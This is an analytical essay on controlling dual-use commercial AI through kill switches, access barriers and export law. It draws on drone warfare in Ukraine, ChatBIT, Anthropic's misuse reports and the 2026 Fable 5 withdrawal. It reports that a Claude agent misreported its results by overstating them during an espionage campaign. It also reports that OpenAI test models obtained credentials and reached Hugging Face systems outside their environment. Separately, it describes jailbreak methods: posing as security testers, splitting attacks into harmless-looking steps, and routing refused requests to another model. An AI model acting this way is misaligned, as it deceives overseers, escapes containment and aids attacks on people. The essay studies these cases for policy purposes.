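# Can kill switches and access barriers keep commercial AI out of weapons?

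## What is dual-use commercial AI, and where can it be controlled?

Most commercial artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use, meaning that it has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. A program that helps a company find flaws in its own software can help an intruder find them too, and a camera drone that follows a cyclist can follow a soldier. Firms generally sell these products to anyone who pays, and some give them away. Governments and developers have tried to keep these products out of weapons by shutting systems down remotely, limiting who can buy or log in, licensing exports, and not publishing the most capable models. How well these measures can work depends heavily on whose computer the AI runs on.

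### Dual-use in speech and in law

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term "dual-use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also serve peaceful purposes. People who work on arms control and export control now use it for anything with both civil and military uses. Outside those circles, it more loosely means a technology with a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Discussions of AI need this looser sense because much of the worry is about gangs, such as those that extort money from hospitals, and they are not military users.

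Export law stays closer to the narrow sense. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, defines a dual-use item as one with both civil applications and applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The EU's 2021 regulation covers items, including software and technology, that serve both civil and military purposes, according to the EUR-Lex summary *Dual-use export controls*.

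These definitions are broad enough to cover AI, but whether an exporter needs a licence depends mostly on whether the item is on a control list. Many of the entries on these lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states formed in 1996. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the members meet each year in Vienna and agree by consensus on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods and technologies, which each state then applies in its own way.

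Such lists work well for goods. The EU's has ten categories, among them nuclear materials, electronics, lasers and avionics, and a typical entry defines an item by technical parameters, such as a laser above a stated power. The tests for software are vaguer. Kolja Brockmann, in a backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Technical information needs one if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A general-purpose model that writes, codes, reads images and answers chemistry questions will usually meet neither test. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper on chip export controls, gives the example of a model that detects illegal fishing vessels and can identify military ones equally well. *Mind the Gap*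 (2024), on commercial models in surveillance and targeting, attributes the difficulty to the technology itself. AI systems are distinguished by what they have learned, and they contain no distinctive hardware or software part that a state could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing.

Export controls fit specialised products better. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged highly application-specific AI software and militarily sensitive data sets to be useful targets for export control, and found that existing rules already cover them. Brockmann adds that many arms makers collect and label their own training data, which makes the intended use easier to prove. The remaining gap is in controls on commercial products.

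Other features of export law widen this gap. Software that the public can get without restriction is generally exempt, so a model that anyone can download tends to fall outside the control lists, even though its availability makes it hard to control. Software transfers are also much harder for authorities to see than physical shipments. Using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the model never leaves the provider's servers, and that US controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' remote use of American software. States also have "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted items bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. But these controls depend on somebody knowing the end use, and a firm with millions of customers rarely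 does.

Lawmakers have been slow to close the gap. In *Double-edged tech*, the Centre for Future Generations (2024) found no widely accepted multilateral framework that explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use. Consensus has since become harder to reach. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the Wassenaar list, after which a growing number of states and the EU adopted their own controls. The EU's latest update took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, by the trade-software firm AEB, lists additions that are largely chipmaking equipment, electronic components and special materials, with no entry for AI models. The US government can act faster by sending a single company a letter telling it that it needs a licence, and in June 2026 it used such a letter against two models from the developer Anthropic.

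*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) compares AI to cryptography because both are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses. The comparison is not encouraging for regulators, since US export controls on strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000.

### What a model consists of

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips,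 and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a model is expensive, but it produces a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model to get outputs, which is called inference.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for instance to make a general model better at reading X-rays. It needs far less computing power than the original training, and it works just as well for removing a model's refusals. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, so part of a model's ability can spread even if nobody copies its weights.

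Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the model's weights, when the developer trains it to refuse certain requests or leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Others work outside the model, where filters block harmful questions and answers, and staff and software watch for suspicious accounts. Users can sometimes get around both kinds by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The distinction matters for control because whoever runs the model can remove the filters and monitoring.

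### Four ways AI reaches a user

| Way of supply | Who can observe the use | Who can change the system | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | The provider | The provider, for all users at once | The provider, for one account or for everybody |
| Installed on the buyer's own computers | The buyer; the vendor only if the software reports back | The buyer within limits; the vendor through updates that the buyer installs | The buyer; the vendor only through a mechanism in the software, such as an expiring licence |
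| Built into a device | The owner; the maker only if the device sends data | The maker through software updates; a skilled owner | The owner; the maker only if the device accepts remote commands or needs periodic approval |
| Published as weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs that copy; nobody can stop them all |

With a hosted model, the user types into an app, or a customer's program sends requests through an interface, and the provider's machines run the model. Because every request goes through the provider, it and any government with power over it have more control here than anywhere else in the table. But the provider can only read a request and must guess its purpose, and closing an account does not retrieve the answers already given. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which changes its behaviour without handing over the weights.

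Software that runs on the buyer's own computers appeals to organisations with secrets, partly because the vendor cannot see how they use it. The vendor can then control use only through the contract and perhaps a technical lock. If the buyer disconnects the machine from the internet, the vendor learns nothing more about what it does, and a lock that depends on contact with the vendor either stops the software or has no effect.

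Devices raise a similar problem, and they are cheaper and more portable. Civilian drones increasingly have AI features that let them navigate on their own and identify and track people or objects. Boulanin and colleagues note that states and armed groups have been quick to use these features in war, even where the maker objects. A maker's policy can't prevent this unless something in the device enforces it. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed any weaponisation of its products, but fighters have still used them on a massive scale.

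Developers have the least control over a model once they publish its weights. A model with downloadable weights is called an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it. Someone who stole a model's weights would be in much the same position as someone who downloaded published ones, possibly with a more capable model. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

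These categories apply more to a particular copy of a model in use than to the model itself. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Many of its users will presumably rent access from a company that runs it for them and, like any other host, can monitor them and cut them off. But that company cannot stop a customer with enough hardware from leaving and running the same weights privately.

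### Weapons uses and the people behind them

Three kinds of weapons use dominate the debate, and AI plays a different part in each.

AI is one component of targeting systems and autonomous weapons, alongside hardware such as aircraft and explosives. The software picks out vehicles or people in drone footage, or guides an aircraft over the last stretch to its target. A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Commercial products matter here because the technology now moves from companies to the military, rather than the other way. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) contrasts satellite navigation, which went from military to consumer use, with AI, where most of the interesting advances come from companies that do not design with military uses in mind.

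The weapon in a cyberattack is software, so an AI model can write all of it. A model running as an agent, which acts on a computer with little supervision, can also carry out the attack. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Few people support banning this ability because defenders want it too.

For chemical and biological weapons, AI mainly supplies knowledge, such as details of pathogens or expert-level laboratory instructions. Developing these weapons also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much these requirements still hold people back. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

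Users differ in resources and skill, so a control that does not stop an army may still stop an amateur. A state can buy chips by the thousand, train or fine-tune its own models and perhaps steal someone else's, so closing its account is only a nuisance. Criminals want money and will rent whatever is cheap and good enough. Armed groups have mostly had to work with what they can buy, especially consumer drones. A lone individual has the least money and skill, and so may gain the most from a capable assistant. This gain is called uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine or a textbook.

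People turned civilian goods into weapons long before AI. Boulanin and colleagues recall that Toyota found its pick-up trucks had become the favourite vehicle of the terrorist organisation ISIS. They argue that AI is different because it lowers the skill needed for sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work at a much larger scale, and may open new ways of doing harm. The first two points seem well supported for cyberattacks. The evidence for the third is thinner. In one experiment, researchers used generative AI to design toxic molecules, but these would still have to be made and turned into weapons. Hosted AI models are also easier to control than trucks, because a provider can withdraw a model within hours, while Toyota could not switch off a truck it had sold.

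### Switches, barriers and withheld models

The measures against weapons use fall into three groups. One is switching off, which means stopping a system, or cutting off access to it, after someone has begun to use it. A kill switch is anything that lets a person or body other than the user do this, such as by closing an account, disabling a drone remotely or shutting down a chip. The phrase has recently taken on a political meaning. Rozenshtein used it for the June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) quotes a European commissioner's aim that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Customers know that a switch that can stop a weapons user can also stop a hospital.

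Raising barriers to access works earlier, by making a system hard for some users to obtain. Identity checks and licences are deliberate barriers, though prices and chip shortages can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Withholding release means keeping a model's weights private, or keeping the whole model in-house, because of what people might do with it. This decision comes first because it largely determines whether a provider can later use a kill switch or check users' identities. The concern behind it is proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors its first holders wanted to exclude.

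Kill switches are also discussed as a way to stop AI systems that disobey their operators. In that case, the operator wants the AI to stop and can control the switch, which has to work even if the AI resists. When the operator is misusing the AI, as a militia might, someone else must control the switch because the operator won't press it. The switch then has to withstand a person who may own the hardware, disconnect it from the network and rewrite the code.

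In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed to be isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, reject the common press description of the models as having gone rogue. They argue that people had disabled the safeguards and failed to seal the environment, and that the models did what their instructions told them to do. On their account, the operator failed to contain the models, and no malicious customer was involved. Identity checks, export licences and rules about publishing weights govern how a model reaches outsiders, so they do not address failures that occur while the developer is still testing its models internally.

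## How have commercial AI systems been turned into weapons or parts of weapons?

Much of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies build drones partly from products that anyone can buy. In other cases, users took a commercial general-purpose model, which they either downloaded or accessed over the internet. Most of the makers had not agreed to these uses, and the users had to add something of their own, such as data, engineering skill or explosives.

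### Drones and small computers in Ukraine

The simplest case is a finished consumer product. Ukrainian forces fly the DJI Mavic, a Chinese camera drone, on short reconnaissance missions, despite the maker's objections. They have no influence over how DJI develops it, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers. They also fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Local firms build these and can modify them at the army's request.

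Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* estimates that an FPV drone costs about $400. Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) puts the larger ten-inch models at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, or up to about $800. The same airframe can serve as a scout, a radio relay, a bomber or a flying bomb, depending on what soldiers attach to it. The British defence institute RUSI (2025) found Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors throughout these drones, even though China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Ukraine has been trying to stop relying on such suppliers. KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, describes a move since 2022 from off-the-shelf components to Ukrainian designs for communications, navigation and autonomy, and puts the country's capacity at 10 million drones a year.

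AI is often added to these drones as a module smaller than a bar of soap, containing a chip with software and sometimes its own camera. The module mainly flies the drone over the last stretch to the target, where jamming tends to cut the pilot's radio link. One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, covers the final 500 metres. According to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), it adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone and makes missions two to five times as likely to succeed, while a human pilot still selects the target. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine, and that soldiers needed at most a day to learn the autonomous features. These figures seem to come mostly from people who make or use the modules, so the exact multiples may be unreliable, but even doubling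 the success rate would more than make up for the added cost.

Ukrainian developers could take much of the software from free, open-source computer-vision projects, but no model they could download or buy in 2022 recognised Russian vehicles from the air. A volunteer team that later joined the defence ministry therefore collected footage, wrote labelling rules, and got other volunteers and private firms to help label the footage. The ministry now lets vetted companies train models on parts of the collection inside a protected system. Developers encrypt the finished software because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks.

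These uses of AI were still a small part of the war in Ukraine in 2024. The army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, while the country built nearly 2 million drones. In March 2026, KSE Institute (2026) still described military AI in Ukraine as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision to strike.

Some Western companies supply this market willingly. Khomenko (2025), in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, reported that the US-German firm Auterion would deliver 33,000 modules under a $50 million contract with the US Department of Defense, or about $1,500 each. Russia has had to use Western hardware without the makers' consent. Its V2U attack drone runs on a Jetson Orin, a palm-sized $249 computer that the US chip company Nvidia intends for developers and students. Ukrainian intelligence found the board inside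 a Chinese-made mini-PC, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, although Nvidia had left the Russian market and US export controls were strict. TechSpot described the same board in another Russian drone, the MS001. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reported that Russia's Geran strike drones had contained the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists, since 2023.

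In July 2026 a Russian drone with an Nvidia minicomputer killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. It adds that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but that it is available on resale markets. The Insider reported that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that the software chose its own target only in the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

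### A military chatbot built on Llama

Chinese military researchers got the model they wanted more easily, because they could download it for free. Meta, the owner of Facebook, publishes the weights of its Llama models, which are large language models (LLMs) that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters investigation (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on military dialogues and called the result ChatBIT. They built it to process intelligence and inform operational decisions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

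Meta's licence forbade military use, and its director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But the researchers were running their own copy of the model, so Meta had no account to close. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as evidence that licence terms for open weights are hard to enforce. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, reached the same conclusion.

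ChatBIT's military value is doubtful. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they defined performance or whether anyone had put the system into service. They fine-tuned it on only 100,000 dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning builds on everything the model has already learned. In another such project, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

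The PLA probably needs American weights less today. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models. But a private copy does not seem to satisfy every user. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a defence researcher with links to the same academy who ran a model on an internal network and used Claude alongside it. Anthropic did not name the other model.

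### Spying and weapons software on hosted models

Anthropic could catch that researcher because Claude is a hosted model. In September 2025 it had detected a much larger operation, a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

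The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude worked for one to four hours for every two to ten minutes of human attention. The group built the software that coordinated the work, but mostly used standard open-source hacking tools. The campaign produced only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its results, listing passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check them.

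Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had taken data from some victims and seems to have passed its access to other teams. Banning Claude accounts would not affect that access. These details come from Anthropic's own records, and the 80–90% figure is a share of the work done, so it does not measure how much the same people would have achieved without AI.

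Others soon used the same method. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. By September 2026, it was finding such semi-automatic attacks by criminals and lone activists as well as states. Free software now reproduces much of the coordinating framework that the Chinese group had to build itself. One activist used stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from someone else's account, which was presumably also charged for it.

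Anthropic also reported six cases from 2025 and 2026 involving conventional weapons, four of which involved software for the weapons themselves. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to work on guidance for a rocket and longer-range missiles. The rocket's flight computer was of a kind found in phones. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

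A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to help write control software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it so that a small language model on board could select targets, including people, and order detonation with no human involved. They trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet and got as far as loading code onto real circuit boards. A researcher with links to a Chinese military academy used Claude to write a program that ranks an enemy's radars and air-defence sites for jamming or attack, and midway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. These people already had the hardware and expertise, and Claude saved them labour.

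### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery program

In the best-known chemical case, a firm that designs medicines with AI misused its own program as a warning. The program proposes new molecules and normally marks them down for predicted toxicity, but the team made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours of computing, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that these included the nerve agent VX and new structures that the program predicted to be even more toxic. The firm presented the experiment at an arms-control conference in 2021, and Fabio Urbina and colleagues published it in 2022. The team withheld the operational details and never made any of the molecules.

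The experiment showed how easily someone with such a program can redirect it. Nobody knows whether the new molecules are as poisonous as predicted. The security scholar Margaret Kosal points out in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that making a toxic chemical and handling it safely until use are difficult even for known agents, and harder for new ones whose properties nobody has studied. Anyone who could do that could presumably make VX, which chemists knew about long before AI. A new molecule's main attraction would be that it might not appear on a control list.

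### Which danger deserves priority

*Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, argues that policymakers have been worrying about the wrong weapons. Armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), and civilians die from its errors, while chemical, biological or nuclear weapons made with a chatbot's help remain hypothetical. The paper's main example is Gaza, where Israel found targets using systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data. The paper acknowledges that these were not general-purpose commercial models. But companies have begun to offer such models for similar work, and Microsoft pitched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to the US military as a battlefield tool. In such sales the maker agrees to military use,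 though the two sides may still dispute the terms, as the Pentagon and Anthropic later did.

They also argue that the focus on mass-casualty weapons has produced the wrong rules. A 2023 US order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but almost no model had reached that threshold, so the order did not affect existing military uses. (President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.) They also consider it futile to keep weights private, because outsiders can extract training data and parameters through a model's ordinary interface. They would prefer to separate military AI from commercial models entirely and to keep personal data out of commercial models' training, since a model trained on such data could help an enemy find people.

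Later evidence supports the diagnosis by Khlaaf and her co-authors better than their remedy. Anthropic's 2026 cases show that AI-assisted surveillance is happening on a large scale. They include a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and a Chinese intelligence unit that once employed many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. But cleaner training data would have made little difference, because the personal data in Mali came from mobile operators, and users elsewhere fed in social-media posts. The Malian system ran on local models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports, and banning the account did not stop it. Khlaaf and her co-authors also overstate the claim about extraction. One paper they cite, *Stealing Part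 of a Production Language Model*, is about extracting part of a model, which is well short of a working copy.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that restricting computing power is not enough to prevent misuse of AI, because small, specialised systems can be dangerous without much of it. Their examples include Ukraine's drones and Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They add that controls on computing power are politically fragile because nobody has settled which harm they should prevent. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule on exports of chips and model weights, and within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule. In December it allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

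Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by intent and capability. An AI system would count as weaponised if somebody deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it could immediately do either. A system that materially helped with either would also count, but a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not. Government testers would measure what systems can do on both cheap and expensive hardware, and officials would use the results to set export limits.

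This would describe the drone war much better than a threshold does, but it would probably not restrain anyone there. An export limit strict enough to cover a $249 board would also restrict much ordinary robotics, and an army that trains a small model on its own footage has no reason to submit it for testing. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers can tune their systems to the tests, and do not claim that computing power is irrelevant.

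People who put catastrophic misuse first can accept most of this, because they worry about the size of the possible harm and about models that nobody can recall after release. Özcan and colleagues concede that there has not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake". An attack drone typically kills a few people at a time, whereas a bird flu strain that spread easily between people could kill far more, because almost nobody is immune and the virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections.

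For a long time, the evidence that commercial AI could help people develop biological weapons came mainly from experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic added five cases of scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support such weapons. In one, a platform gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's own claims were weaker: it did not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The cases do show that researchers at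 worrying institutions want these models and will go to some trouble to get them. Laboratory trials are needed to measure how much the models would add to what such researchers, or complete novices, can already do.

The two camps disagree mainly about what governments should focus on. Limits on frontier models would do little to address the threat from drones, and rules on personal data wouldn't help much against viruses.

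### How much AI the weapons needed

A ban on the best AI models of the day would not have changed any of these cases. The drones in Ukraine needed advanced AI the least, and most of those built in 2024 had no AI guidance. Gupta and Reddie describe the models on the others as having millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest LLMs, and running on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. A narrow program generated the toxic molecules in a few hours of computing, and ChatBIT was built on an early version of Llama.

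The 2025 spying campaign depended on a leading hosted model, but similar campaigns may soon not need one. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried the open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. The builders of rockets and drone swarms used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable or Mythos. Given their skills, they could probably have written the code without any of these models, but more slowly.

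Access to the strongest models may matter most in biology. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this kind of work on the better models, so the researcher could use only the weakest ones, which Anthropic judged to have given mainly clerical help.

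## Can a model that runs on its maker's servers be switched off?

Switching off a hosted model is technically easy. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within about five hours of receiving a US government order. Cutting off only a weapons user is much harder, because the provider often cannot find out what it needs to know about the user. Wider measures require less knowledge, but they also cut off more people who have done nothing wrong.

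### From one account to the whole model

A provider's narrowest option is to suspend an account. To pick the right one, it has to recognise from the requests that somebody is building a weapon or breaking into a network, and then find the other accounts the same people use, as Anthropic did after it noticed the 2025 spying campaign. Such searches need records, so Anthropic keeps customers' Claude Fable 5 data for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this policy causes real problems with customers. Many of them presumably do not want a supplier to hold their secrets. A ban also does little to stop someone from signing up again under another name or using a stolen account.

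A provider can instead leave accounts open and disable one capability for everybody. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter requests and answers. Anthropic doesn't need to know who the user is, but the classifiers must tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and in cybersecurity an attacker and a defender may ask the same question. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's response, a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who tricks them slightly still gets nothing dangerous. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model, and many users complained.

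Slowing the service takes even less judgement, because the provider needs to know only how heavily an account uses the model. It can then limit how many requests the account makes or how much computing power it gets. This would hamper an automated attack on dozens of organisations and give staff time to investigate. It would also delay a company with a large but innocent job, and it would barely hinder somebody who needs a few good answers about a pathogen.

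A provider can withdraw a model from everyone without knowing anything about its users. It only has to decide, or hear from a government, that the model is too dangerous to offer. Less drastic options are to return to an earlier model or to serve only approved customers, though approving customers requires finding out who they are. Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone because a government ordered it to exclude a group that it had no means of identifying.

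### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection.

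On Thursday night Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

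In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited export laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Because an internet address shows only a user's rough location, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

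Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the controls until 30 June, when the government lifted them for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos 5.

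The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser quoted by Rozenshtein, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, so the order named only Anthropic's. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their talks.

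Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic later gave the same problems to other models, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to them.

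Anthropic has the better case on this bypass because it published a comparison that others can repeat, while the government published nothing. But the government's general worry was more reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and only safeguards keep Fable 5 users from using the same abilities. The company also said that somebody would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Officials who cannot tell in an afternoon whether a bypass is narrow or universal have some reason to ask for a pause.

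They had much less reason to ban people by nationality. The order as written let an American criminal use Fable 5 but shut out a Canadian hospital's security team. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights might also have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The two sides eventually settled on a narrower measure. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the ban, and found them extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the ban.

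Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much more work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. With an agreed scale, both sides might have concluded that the Amazon finding called for a new filter rather than a recall, though the scale would not have helped officials decide whom to cut off.

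### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

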